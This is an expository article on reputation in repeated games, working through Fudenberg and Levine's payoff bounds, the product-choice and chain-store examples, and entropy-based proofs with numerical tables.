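# Reputation bounds in repeated games: Fudenberg and Levine's theorems, the patience of the uninformed player, and bargaining with a low type

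## Repeated games, patience and private types

Game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice again and again and remember what happened before. Economists use such games to study why firms keep up the quality of their goods, or why a monopolist might sell at a loss to drive off a newcomer. In both cases, past conduct seems to shape what others expect, which is roughly what people mean by a reputation.

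Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's theory of reputation depends on private information. The informed player knows her own motives, but the uninformed player does not, and he thinks there is a small chance that she will stick to one course of action whatever happens. She can then gain by acting as if she were committed to it. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that if the right kind of commitment has any positive probability, a sufficiently patient informed player earns nearly as much as if she could publicly commit herself.

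The patient player in that theorem is the informed one. Each of her opponents plays once, after seeing all earlier play, and cares only about that period's payoff. He has no reason to fear later punishment, so he plays his best reply to whatever action he expects from her. Patience on the uninformed side is a separate assumption, under which the result may fail. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, explains that a long-lived opponent may suspect that she will keep to her action only until he plays his best reply to it, and will then punish him. If he never makes that reply, watching her keep to the action can't refute his suspicion, because the punishment is never triggered. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, lists two ways to break the reputation result. One is to make the uninformed player a long-run player too, and the other is to let his payoff depend directly on the informed player's private information.

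### The stage game and its repetition

The stage game is the game played in a single period. It consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the product-choice game as its main example. A firm chooses high effort (H) or low effort (L), and at the same time a customer chooses a customised product (c) or a standard one (s). The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

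| | c | s |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| L | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm one unit more than high effort, whatever the customer does. If the customer puts probability $p$ on high effort, H, then the customised product, c, is worth $3p$ to him and s is worth $1+p$, so he chooses c when $p$ is above one half and is indifferent when $p$ is one half.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. The stage game has one Nash equilibrium, low effort and the standard product, which pays each side 1. Both sides would prefer high effort and the customised product.

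A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to when she foresees his play and responds as well as she can. The firm's is 1, because it can choose between payoffs of 0 and 1 if its opponent plays s, and any chance that the opponent plays c only improves its options.

Now let the firm face a new customer in every period, without end, and let each customer see what the firm did before. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible history. The firm ranks streams of payoffs $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ by their discounted average,

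$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t u_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. The factor $1-\delta$ keeps the total on the scale of the stage game, so that 2 in every period has a discounted average of exactly 2. Patience means a $\delta$ near 1, and it makes any fixed number of bad periods cheap. A loss of one unit in each of the first ten periods costs the firm about 0.65 when $\delta=0.9$ and about 0.01 when $\delta=0.999$.

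### What patience allows when nothing is private

Suppose first that everybody knows the firm's payoffs. Low effort and the standard product in every period is still an equilibrium, with payoff 1. Now suppose instead that the firm works hard and customers choose c until the firm shirks, after which both sides play L and s forever. The firm gets 2 in every period if it never shirks. If it shirks, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later period, an average of $3(1-\delta)+\delta = 3-2\delta$. Never shirking is therefore at least as good whenever $\delta$ is one half or more.

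The firm can also get any expected payoff in between. If a public coin toss before the first period selects the good equilibrium with probability $q$ and the bad one otherwise, this payoff is $1+q$, where $q$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

The firm's equilibrium payoff is at least 1, since it can always choose L, and at most 2. To prove the upper bound, let $\bar v$ be the supremum of the firm's equilibrium payoffs at a given $\delta$. A customer chooses c in the first period only if he expects H with probability at least one half. H must then be one of the firm's optimal choices, so the firm's payoff is no higher than what it gets from H, which is at most 2 today and at most $\bar v$ from tomorrow on. If the customer chooses s, the firm gets at most 1 today and at most $\bar v$ from tomorrow on. In both cases the firm's payoff is at most $2(1-\delta)+\delta\bar v$, so $\bar v \le 2(1-\delta)+\delta\bar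 v$, which reduces to $\bar v \le 2$.

This argument adapts one from *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990), which proves the general result, a folk theorem for one long-run player and short-lived opponents. (Folk theorems show that almost any reasonable payoff can arise in equilibrium if players are patient enough.) The lower limit is the long-run player's minmax payoff, with the opponents restricted to actions that are a best reply to something she could do. The upper limit is the most she can get when her opponents reply optimally, counting only the least profitable of the actions she mixes if she randomises. Every payoff from the lower limit to the upper is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff once $\delta$ is high enough. Subgame perfection means that the strategies remain in equilibrium after every history, so every threat is credible.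 The result does not need the public coin, because the opponents can instead keep a tally of what the long-run player has earned, compare it with a target and switch to a less generous equilibrium whenever she is ahead.

Facing short-lived opponents instead of a long-run one can lower the highest payoff a long-run player can earn and raise the lowest payoff she can be held to. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) treats the case where all players are long-run. In that case, a single patient customer in the product-choice game could put up with low effort in some periods as long as he averaged more than his minmax payoff of 1. The firm could then earn anything up to nearly $8/3$ by shirking in almost two periods out of three. A customer who buys only once will not accept low effort, because he has no later periods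 to make up for it. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example of the second effect, in which an opponent could hold the long-run player to −2, but only by taking an action that is always bad for himself. A short-lived opponent never takes that action, so she can be held to no less than 0.

The theorem allows the firm any payoff from 1 to 2, so it doesn't give a sharp prediction. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the model doesn't capture the intuition that the firm's payoff should be near the top of this range because a firm that always works hard should eventually convince its customers. After any history, the rest of the game is identical to the game at the start, so a thousand periods of high effort give a customer no reason to expect high effort in the next.

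### The commitment payoff

If the firm could announce its effort in advance and bind itself, how much would it earn? Write $u_1$ for the payoff of player 1, the informed player, and $BR_2(a_1)$ for the set of the opponent's best replies to her action $a_1$. The commitment payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, is

$$u_1^* = \max_{a_1}\;\min_{a_2 \in BR_2(a_1)} u_1(a_1,a_2).$$

The inner minimum matters only when the opponent has several best replies. The formula then uses the worst one for the long-run player. In the product-choice game, the best reply to H is c, which gives the firm 2, and the best reply to L is s, which gives the firm 1. The commitment action is therefore H, and the commitment payoff is 2.

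That is also the top of the folk theorem's interval, so a guarantee of nearly 2 would rule out almost every equilibrium in the previous section, including the one in which the firm never works.

The maximum here is over pure actions only. A firm that could commit to randomising, with H slightly more likely than L, would still sell the customised product every time and earn close to 2.5.

### The chain-store paradox

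The idea that a small doubt about a player's motives might select among equilibria came from a puzzle about finite games. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, describes a monopolist who faces potential entrants one after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out the payoffs as follows. If the entrant stays out, he gets 0 and the monopolist gets $a$, which is more than 1. If he enters and the monopolist acquiesces, he gets $b$, between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If he enters and the monopolist fights, he gets $b-1$, a loss, and the monopolist gets −1.

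By backward induction, every entrant comes in and the monopolist never fights. Fighting the last entrant would deter nobody, so the monopolist doesn't fight him. The last entrant therefore comes in whatever happened before, so fighting the second-to-last entrant is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant. Common sense suggests instead that the monopolist should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. Selten thought the backward-induction result so implausible that he looked for an alternative in a theory of limited rationality.

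Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational and changed what the entrants know. In their model, there is a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary monopolist then has a reputation to protect, because giving way once would prove that it is not strong. In their equilibrium, an entrant with $n$ stages left, including his own, stays out if he puts a probability above $b^n$ on the strong type, and comes in if the probability is below $b^n$. If $b=1/2$ and the initial probability is $1/10$, the first entrant to come in is the third from last, because $1/10$ is above $1/16$ but below $1/8$. With a thousand entrants, the first 997 stay out even though no fight has taken place.

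Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach the same kind of equilibrium in a slightly different way. In their model, entrants believe there is a small chance that the incumbent follows a simple rule, either always fighting or always sharing the market. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to common knowledge. Every entrant is certain that the incumbent prefers to give way, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on, so no number of fights can change their minds. They also show that with an endless line of entrants, the threat to fight is credible even without doubt about the incumbent's motives. But many other equilibria then exist too, which is the same difficulty the folk theorem raises.

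Deterrence in these models depends on entrants learning about the monopolist only from its own conduct. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) let outside news about the monopolist's type arrive in every period. The news tends to expose an ordinary monopolist, which weakens its motive to build a reputation. Full deterrence then persists in very long games only if the cost of a fight is below a threshold, which stays finite however patient the monopolist is.

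The 1982 results are also limited because they depend on which unusual type the modeller adds. Wolitzky observes that a small chance that the incumbent always gives way would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin had shown more generally that, in games among long-run players, a modeller can obtain almost any payoff above that of a stage-game equilibrium by choosing a suitable unusual type. A theory whose predictions depend this heavily on the modeller's choice of type explains little about reputation.

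### Types, prior beliefs and uniform bounds

Fudenberg and Levine avoided this problem by finding a bound on payoffs that holds in every equilibrium, instead of solving for a particular one. A type is a complete description of the informed player's motives, which she knows and her opponents do not. The normal type has the ordinary payoffs of the game. A commitment type plays one fixed strategy whatever happens, such as H in every period. The prior belief is the probability that opponents assign to each type before play begins, and they update it by Bayes' rule as they observe play. In a Nash equilibrium of the game with these types, the normal type maximises her discounted average payoff given her opponents' behaviour, and each opponent plays a best reply to what he expects after every history that has positive probability in equilibrium.

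A commitment type can be modeled as a rational player with unusual payoffs. For example, the firm that always works hard could receive 1 in any period in which it chooses H and 0 in any other. Mailath and Samuelson add that the fixed action must be dominant in the repeated game, and that dominance in the stage game is not enough. L is dominant for the ordinary firm in the stage game, yet that firm may choose H for years.

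A uniform bound is a floor under the normal type's payoff that holds in every Nash equilibrium and whatever other types are possible. In the version given by Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, it reads

$$v \;\ge\; \delta^{\kappa}u_1^* + (1-\delta^{\kappa})\,u_m ,$$

where $v$ is the normal type's payoff and $u_m$ is the worst she can get in one period while taking the commitment action. The content lies in what $\kappa$ may depend on. Fix the stage game and the prior probability $\mu^*$ of the type committed to that action. One number $\kappa$ then serves for all discount factors and for all lists of other types, however many and however strange. A modeller who adds a firm that always shirks, or one that works hard only on alternate days, need not touch $\kappa$, provided $\mu^*$ stays the same.

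For the product-choice firm, $u_1^*=2$ and $u_m=0$, so the lower bound on its payoff is $2\delta^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ were 10, the firm would be guaranteed about 1.81 at $\delta=0.99$ and about 1.98 at $\delta=0.999$. The formula depends on the firm still being in business after those $\kappa$ periods. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games where a bad enough run ends the relationship permanently.

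The bound is not uniform in $\mu^*$, the prior probability of the committed type. As $\mu^*$ falls, $\kappa$ grows, and at any fixed discount factor the floor sinks to $u_m$ as $\mu^*$ goes to zero. But the decline is slow. Wolitzky notes that the shortfall from the commitment payoff is of the order of $(1-\delta)\log(1/\mu^*)$, so a patient player can earn close to the commitment payoff even when $\mu^*$ is far smaller than $1-\delta$.

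## Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 bound and its proof

The uniform bound depends on the number $\kappa$, which Fudenberg and Levine derived with a counting argument. An opponent who sees the committed action after thinking it unlikely must raise his belief in the commitment type, and a probability can double only a limited number of times before it reaches 1.

### The theorem

One informed player meets a new opponent in each period $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. They simultaneously choose actions from finite sets, and every later opponent sees both choices. Before play begins, the informed player privately learns her type, which is drawn from a finite or countably infinite set. This set must contain the normal type and a type that has prior probability $\mu^*$ and plays the commitment action $a_1^*$ in every period.

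Fudenberg and Levine proved that for each stage game and each $\mu^* > 0$ there is a whole number $\kappa$ such that

$$v \;\ge\; \delta^{\kappa}u_1^* + (1-\delta^{\kappa})\,u_m$$

in every Nash equilibrium, where $v$ is the normal type's payoff and $u_m$ is the least she can get in one period while playing $a_1^*$. Since $\kappa$ does not depend on $\delta$, the right-hand side tends to $u_1^*$ as $\delta$ tends to 1. For any shortfall $\varepsilon$, however small, there is therefore a discount factor above which no equilibrium gives her less than $u_1^*-\varepsilon$.

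Without private types, as in the folk theorem, a higher discount factor allows more equilibrium payoffs. When the possible types include the commitment type, a higher discount factor instead makes the prediction sharper, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*.

### When one surprise is enough

In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) works out a simple case of the product-choice game. Customers believe that the firm is either normal or a type that always works hard, and the normal firm does not randomise in equilibrium. If the normal firm works hard in every period, customers always choose the customised product c and the firm gets 2. Otherwise, its strategy is to shirk for the first time in some period $t$. Before $t$, both types work hard, so customers choose c.

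Now let the normal firm deviate by working hard in period $t$ and ever after. The customer in period $t$ may choose the standard product s, so the firm may get 0 in that period. The next customer has seen high effort at a moment when a normal firm would have shirked. He concludes that he faces the committed type, and he and everyone after him choose c. The deviation pays at least

$$2 - 2(1-\delta)\delta^{t} \;\ge\; 2\delta .$$

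In equilibrium the normal firm cannot gain by deviating, so its payoff is at least $2\delta$, which is 1.98 when $\delta = 0.99$.

This argument works only if the first unexpected H reveals the firm's type, which it may not do if the normal firm randomises. Suppose customers expect the normal firm to work hard with probability 0.4. A customer who initially assigns probability 0.01 to the committed type raises it only to about 0.025 after seeing H. Other types on the list can weaken the evidence in the same way. The general proof therefore allows for several surprises and limits their number.

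### The counting lemma

Take any equilibrium and any history in which the informed player has chosen $a_1^*$ in every period so far. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the opponent in period $t$ gives to the commitment type, and let $\pi_t$ be the probability he gives to seeing $a_1^*$ in that period. The two are related by

$$\pi_t = \mu_t + (1-\mu_t)\,q_t ,$$

where $q_t$ is the average probability with which all the other types, including the normal one, would play $a_1^*$ at this point.

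Suppose the informed player chooses $a_1^*$ again. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the commitment type is the probability that she is committed and plays $a_1^*$, divided by the probability that she plays $a_1^*$ at all. The commitment type plays it for certain, so the numerator is just $\mu_t$:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu_t}{\pi_t}.$$

The opponent's action in period $t$ carries no information about her type, because he chose it without knowing her type. Manea keeps that action in the calculation and shows that it cancels.

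Since $\pi_t$ is at most 1, the belief never falls along this history. If the opponent thought $a_1^*$ had probability at most $p$, where $p$ is some number below 1, then seeing it multiplies the belief by at least $1/p$. Applying the formula from the first period onward gives

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{\mu^*}{\pi_0\,\pi_1\cdots\pi_t} \;\le\; 1 ,$$

so the product of the opponents' forecasts can never drop below $\mu^*$. If $n$ of those forecasts are $p$ or less, their product is at most $p^n$. Hence $p^n \ge \mu^*$, and taking logarithms,

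$$n \;\le\; \frac{\ln \mu^*}{\ln p}.$$

The lemma limits how many surprising periods there can be, but not when they occur. There might be two at the start and another in period 400, if some type on the list works hard until that period and then stops.

The calculation uses no payoffs. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, notes that the argument does not depend on either player's discount factor, so a single $\kappa$ works for all discount factors. The argument does require $\mu^*$ to be positive. If no type on the list were certain to keep playing $a_1^*$, a long run of $a_1^*$ might have probability zero in some equilibrium, and Bayes' rule would then not restrict what opponents believe after seeing one.

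### From forecasts to payoffs

The next step is to show that an opponent who is confident enough of seeing $a_1^*$ will reply to it optimally. Let $a_2$ be an action that is not a best reply to $a_1^*$, and let $b_2$ be one that is. If $a_1^*$ occurs, $b_2$ gives the opponent more than $a_2$ by some amount $g > 0$. If another action occurs, $a_2$ may do better than $b_2$, by some amount $m$ at most. He therefore prefers $b_2$ whenever $\pi_t\, g > (1-\pi_t)\, m$, that is, whenever

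$$\pi_t > \frac{m}{g+m}.$$

Each wrong action has such a threshold, and it is below 1. Because the opponent has finitely many actions, the largest threshold is also below 1, and we use it as $p$ in the lemma. In the product-choice game, $g$ and $m$ are both 1, so the customer's threshold is $p = 1/2$.

Whenever $\pi_t$ is above $p$, a short-lived opponent chooses some best reply to $a_1^*$. The commitment payoff $u_1^*$ is defined using the best reply that is worst for the informed player, so she gets at least $u_1^*$ in that period.

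Now suppose she plays $a_1^*$ in every period. She gets at least $u_1^*$ in all but $\kappa$ periods, where $\kappa$ is $\ln\mu^*/\ln p$ rounded down, and at least $u_m$ in the rest. The bad periods do the most damage if they all come at the start, because early periods have the most weight in the discounted average. The first $\kappa$ periods together have weight

$$(1-\delta)(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{\kappa-1}) = 1-\delta^{\kappa},$$

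so playing $a_1^*$ forever is worth at least $\delta^{\kappa}u_1^* + (1-\delta^{\kappa})u_m$. The normal type is free to do this. In a Nash equilibrium no strategy open to her pays more than the one she uses, so her equilibrium payoff is at least as large, which completes the proof.

The proof needs no refinement of Nash equilibrium, because when the normal type copies the commitment type, play stays on histories that have positive probability, where Nash equilibrium already requires opponents to reply optimally. Wolitzky adds that the result holds even without Nash equilibrium, as long as the opponents reply optimally to some strategy of the normal type, not necessarily the one she uses, and she replies optimally to what they do.

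### A firm with a prior of 0.01

Suppose the product-choice firm has a prior probability of 0.01 of being the type that always works hard. Since $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.5$ is about 6.64, a firm that always works hard meets at most 6 customers who choose s. Each of these customers thought high effort had probability at most 1/2, so observing it at least doubles the belief that the firm is the type that always works hard. Six doublings raise that belief from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it past 1.

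Six bad periods are possible only if the customers' forecasts of high effort in those periods average close to one half. The product of the six forecasts must be at least 0.01, and six forecasts of 0.46 already give a smaller product. More pessimistic customers learn faster, so two forecasts of 0.1 would bring the product down to 0.01 and rule out any further bad periods.

The worst the firm can get while working hard is 0, so its floor is $2\delta^6$, which is about 1.88 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 1.06 at 0.9. The firm can always get 1 by shirking, so the floor at 0.9 barely improves on this, and the bound is no help for discount factors below about 0.89. The table gives the floor for other priors.

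| Prior of the hard-working type | Most bad periods | Floor at $\delta=0.9$ | Floor at $\delta=0.99$ | Floor at $\delta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Each time the prior halves, one more bad period becomes possible and the floor is multiplied by $\delta$. This reduction is much smaller when $\delta$ is close to 1. At $\delta = 0.9$ the floor is above 1 only if the prior is above 1/128, while at $\delta = 0.99$ any prior above about $1.7\times10^{-21}$ is enough.

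### What customers learn

The proof does not require opponents to become convinced that they face the commitment type, and Mailath gives an equilibrium in which they never do. Suppose the firm may be normal, may always work hard, or may always shirk. The normal firm works hard and customers choose the customised product, $c$, as long as nobody has departed from high effort and $c$. After any departure, the normal firm shirks forever and customers no longer choose $c$. This is an equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least 1/2 and the prior probability of the type that always shirks is below 1/2.

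Suppose the priors are 0.79 for the normal type, 0.01 for the type that always works hard and 0.20 for the type that always shirks. The first period of high effort rules out the shirking type and raises the belief in the hard-working type from 0.01 to $0.01/0.80 = 0.0125$. The belief stays there because the two remaining types behave identically. Customers still choose c in every period, and the firm gets 2.

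Wolitzky notes that by always playing $a_1^*$, the informed player convinces her opponents that she will play it again, but not necessarily that she is committed to it. This is enough, because a short-lived opponent only needs to know what she will do in the current period.

### What the normal type does

The bound also doesn't determine how the normal type behaves, because copying the commitment type is only an option for her. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, work out how often a patient player must play the commitment action in equilibrium. They consider games with a single commitment type, in which the commitment payoff is above the minmax payoff and the informed player has an incentive to deviate from $a_1^*$ when her opponent replies to it. The product-choice game is one of these.

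Their lower limit for the firm comes from a small optimisation problem. Suppose that in two-thirds of the periods the firm works hard with probability one half, which is just enough for customers to choose c, and earns 2.5 on average. In the other third it shirks, customers choose s, and it earns 1. Its overall average is 2, the commitment payoff, yet it works hard only one-third of the time. Li and Pei prove that a sufficiently patient firm has equilibria in which the discounted frequency of high effort is arbitrarily close to one-third, and others in which it is 1. The frequency cannot be appreciably below one-third.

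The customers average 4/3 in the pattern with the least effort, compared with 3 if the firm always works hard. The theorem guarantees a payoff only for the firm, so the customers may get just a small part of the benefit that a reputation for hard work seems to promise.

A firm that shirks in public proves that it is normal. From then on, the game is the ordinary repeated game without private types, in which any payoff from 1 to 2 can arise if the firm is patient. The floor therefore applies to the firm's expected payoff at the start of play, and the firm may get much less after some later histories.

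Manea also gives an upper bound for equilibria in which the normal type does not randomise. The proof uses the same counting argument, applied to the normal type's own behaviour. Opponents give the normal type a positive prior, so she can surprise them only a limited number of times. In every other period they reply optimally to what she does, and then, apart from ties, she can't get more than $u_1^*$. If the firm is normal with probability 0.99 and committed to hard work with probability 0.01, customers always expect the normal firm's actual effort with probability at least 0.99, so they always choose the right product for that effort. The normal firm's payoff is then at most 2. Together with Mailath's lower bound of $2\delta$, this puts the payoff in any such equilibrium between 1.98 and 2 when $\delta=0.99$.

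### Why other types do not matter

The other types affect the proof only through the forecast $\pi_t$. If they are likely to play $a_1^*$, the forecast is high and the opponent replies to $a_1^*$, even though he learns little about which type he faces. If the forecast is low because they are unlikely to play it, the opponent may reply to something else, but his belief in the commitment type jumps when he sees $a_1^*$. Such jumps can happen only a limited number of times, so the informed player gets her commitment payoff in all other periods.

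A large prior probability on strange types can speed up learning. Suppose the prior is 0.98 on a firm that always shirks and 0.01 each on the normal type and the hard-working type. The first customer then expects high effort with probability at most 0.02, so if he sees it, the belief in the hard-working type rises from 0.01 to at least one half. Mailath mentions subtler types, such as one that works hard only in even periods and one that works hard until some date and then stops. These can delay a surprise, but they can't increase the number of surprises the bound allows.

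The theorem thus avoids the problem Fudenberg and Maskin raised, that the modeller's choice of one unusual type settles the prediction. Schmidt objects that a modeller who lets players be unsure of each other's motives has no reason to allow only one kind of unusual motive. If the commitment type is also possible, adding Fudenberg and Maskin's types does not change the lower bound on the long-run player's payoff when opponents are short-lived.

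The bound depends on the commitment type being possible. Mailath notes that if the firm can only be normal or a type that always shirks, the set of equilibria barely changes. The proof applies to any other action that some type is committed to, and gives a floor equal to what that action earns against the best reply that is worst for the firm. For low effort this floor is 1, which the firm can get without any reputation. Mailath and Samuelson observe that, against short-lived opponents, commitment types whose behaviour depends on the history never give a higher bound than types that repeat one action.

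### Long finite games

The lemma's bound on the number of surprises doesn't depend on how long the game lasts, so it also applies to games with a known last period. If the product-choice game lasts $T$ periods and the firm weights them equally, it earns an average of at least $2(T-6)/T$ by working hard throughout when the prior is 0.01. That is 1.88 for 100 periods and 1.988 for 1,000. Without private types, the same game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the firm shirks in every period and earns an average of 1, however long the game is.

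A normal firm certainly shirks in the last period, and it may shirk in a few periods before that. Customers near the end know this and may well choose s. The limit of six already includes these customers, since a firm that keeps working hard can meet at most six customers who choose s over the whole game.

The chain-store game is a good check on the count. An entrant who expects a fight with probability $\pi$ gets $b-\pi$ by entering, so he stays out whenever $\pi$ is above $b$, and the threshold $p$ is $b$. With $b = 1/2$ and a prior of 1/10 on the strong type, $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.5$ is about 3.3. A monopolist that always fights therefore faces at most 3 entries. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson calculated by backward induction, the first entrant to come in is the third from last, so the largest possible number of entries is also 3. (The moves in this game are sequential, which can weaken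 the theorem. It does no harm here, because the monopolist's response stays hidden only when the entrant stays out, and that is what the monopolist wants.)

### The premises

The proof needs four conditions, each at a particular step.

- Some type has fixed behaviour. The numerator in Bayes' rule is $\mu_t$ because the commitment type is certain to play $a_1^*$, whatever has happened before. A buyer who merely values a good less than other buyers do is a different matter, because he may find it worthwhile to vary his behaviour.
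- Opponents see the informed player's actions. If they see only a noisy signal, the belief in the commitment type can go down as well as up while she plays $a_1^*$. If moves are sequential, a customer who declines to buy may learn nothing about what the firm would have done.
- Opponents are short-lived. Otherwise an opponent might be almost sure of seeing $a_1^*$ and still not reply to it optimally. Schmidt suggests one reason, which is that he may accept losses now to find out which type he faces.
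- The informed player is patient, and the game lasts long enough for her patience to pay. Her losses have weight $1-\delta^{\kappa}$, which is small only if $\delta$ is near 1.

The theorem also assumes that the opponent cares about what the informed player does and not about who she is, which is automatically true in the simple examples. Wolitzky gives an example where this assumption fails, a restaurant whose customers want to eat there only if the cook is both skilled and hard-working. A cook who works hard every night persuades them that she will work hard tomorrow, but they may still think she has no skill and stay away. Pei proved that in games like this the informed player's guarantee can fail in general. It still holds if opponents have only two actions and the payoffs make hard work a sign of skill, and Wolitzky counts the restaurant among the games that qualify.

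## Bounds when actions are seen imperfectly

The counting argument works because a customer who sees high effort can only raise his belief in the hard-working type. Customers often see only an imperfect sign of effort, such as a review that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a good review follows high effort with probability 2/3 and low effort with probability 1/3. Suppose also that a customer gives the hard-working type a probability of 0.01 and expects every other type to work hard with probability 0.4. A good review raises his belief in the hard-working type to about 0.014, and a bad one lowers it to about 0.006. A firm that always works hard still gets a bad review one time in three, so the belief can fall as well as rise, and the limit on how many times it can double no longer limits the number of bad periods.

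### The 1992 theorem

Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that a patient player keeps her guarantee when opponents see only a signal whose distribution depends on her action. A commitment type may also play a mixed action, drawing its action from the same lottery in every period.

The theorem requires the action to be statistically identified, meaning that no other action, pure or mixed, produces the same distribution of signals. High effort in the review example is identified, because anything else the firm does lowers the frequency of good reviews. But if the firm can also choose a middle level of effort that earns a good review half the time, customers cannot tell a firm that always makes this middle effort from one that tosses a fair coin between high and low effort. A reputation for middle effort then guarantees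 the firm only what it earns against the worst reply to any behaviour that produces the same reviews.

If the firm's actions are identified, and the possible types include commitments close to every mixed action, the floor for a very patient player rises to

$$u_1^{**}=\sup_{\alpha_1}\;\min_{a_2\in BR_2(\alpha_1)}u_1(\alpha_1,a_2),$$

where $\alpha_1$ ranges over mixed actions. For the product-choice firm this is 2.5, which commitments to work hard slightly more than half the time approach but never reach.

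Fudenberg and Levine also proved an upper bound. Under statistical identification, and for all but exceptional payoffs, both bounds converge to $u_1^{**}$ as the discount factor tends to 1. In this limit, the bounds determine the patient player's payoff exactly, as long as the list of commitment types is rich enough.

### Gossner's proof by relative entropy

The 1992 proof relied on advanced results about martingales, which are random processes with no tendency to rise or fall on average. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, replaced them with a short argument from information theory. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $P$ is

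$$d(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The relative entropy of $P$ with respect to $Q$ measures the average error of someone who expects $Q$ when the outcomes come from $P$, and it is zero only if the two are the same. If an observer thinks a coin is fair but it always lands heads, his error is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per toss. If it lands heads two times in three, his error is about 0.057 per toss.

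Suppose the informed player copies a commitment type that has prior probability $\mu^*$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of signals $x$ if she is that type, and $Q(x)$ the probability her opponents assign to it. They believe she is that type with probability $\mu^*$, so $Q(x)$ is at least $\mu^* P(x)$. The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is therefore at most $1/\mu^*$, so the relative entropy, which measures the opponents' error in predicting the whole sequence, is at most $\ln(1/\mu^*)$, however long the sequence is.

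The error in predicting a sequence is the sum of the expected errors in predicting each signal from the ones before it. This is the chain rule for relative entropy. Let $d_t$ be the error of the opponent in period $t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[d_t]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\mu^*} .$$

With a prior of 0.01, the errors over the infinite game add up to at most 4.6. Like the counting lemma, this limit holds for all payoffs, discount factors and lists of other types. When opponents see a pure action directly, $d_t$ equals $-\ln\pi_t$, where $\pi_t$ is the forecast in the counting lemma. The inequality is then an average version of the earlier result that the product of the forecasts is at least $\mu^*$.

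The last step turns errors into payoffs. In the product-choice game, a customer chooses c whenever his error is below some critical value $\bar\varepsilon$, which depends on what he sees. A firm that always works hard therefore gets 2 in a period with $d_t<\bar\varepsilon$ and at least 0 otherwise. In both cases it gets at least $2-2d_t/\bar\varepsilon$, a straight line that starts at 2 and reaches 0 at the critical error. (For other games, Mailath and Samuelson use the largest convex function that lies below the true payoffs.) The discounted average of the errors is at most $(1-\delta)\ln(1/\mu^*)$, so the firm's payoff from working hard forever is at least

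$$2\left(1-\frac{(1-\delta)\ln(1/\mu^*)}{\bar\varepsilon}\right).$$

As in the 1989 proof, this is a floor under the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

Mailath and Samuelson note that the argument works equally well if each customer sees a private signal of the firm's effort instead of a public one.

### What noise costs the product-choice firm

When customers see effort directly, the critical error is $\ln 2$, because a customer stops choosing c when he thinks the probability of high effort is at most one half. At a prior of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy argument gives a floor of about 1.87, only slightly below the 1.88 from the counting argument.

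When reviews are right two times in three, a customer on the verge of switching expects a good review half the time, but the true frequency is 2/3. The critical error is only about 0.057, so each bad period uses up much less of the 4.6. The expected number of customers who choose s can be as high as 81, compared with about 6.6 before. At a discount factor of 0.99, the floor drops to about 0.37, which is useless because the firm can get 1 by shirking. At 0.999, the floor is about 1.84. The table adds a type that works hard with probability 2/3, again with a prior of 0.01.

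| Type copied | What customers see | Critical error | Floor at $\delta=0.99$ | Floor at $\delta=0.999$ | Floor at $\delta=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always works hard | Effort | 0.693 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Always works hard | Reviews | 0.057 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Works hard 2/3 of the time | Effort | 0.057 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 2.32 |
| Works hard 2/3 of the time | Reviews | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 2.18 |

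Copying the mixed type can give the firm a payoff of up to 7/3, but its behaviour is closer to the point at which customers switch, so they take longer to learn enough. Only a very patient firm does better by copying it.

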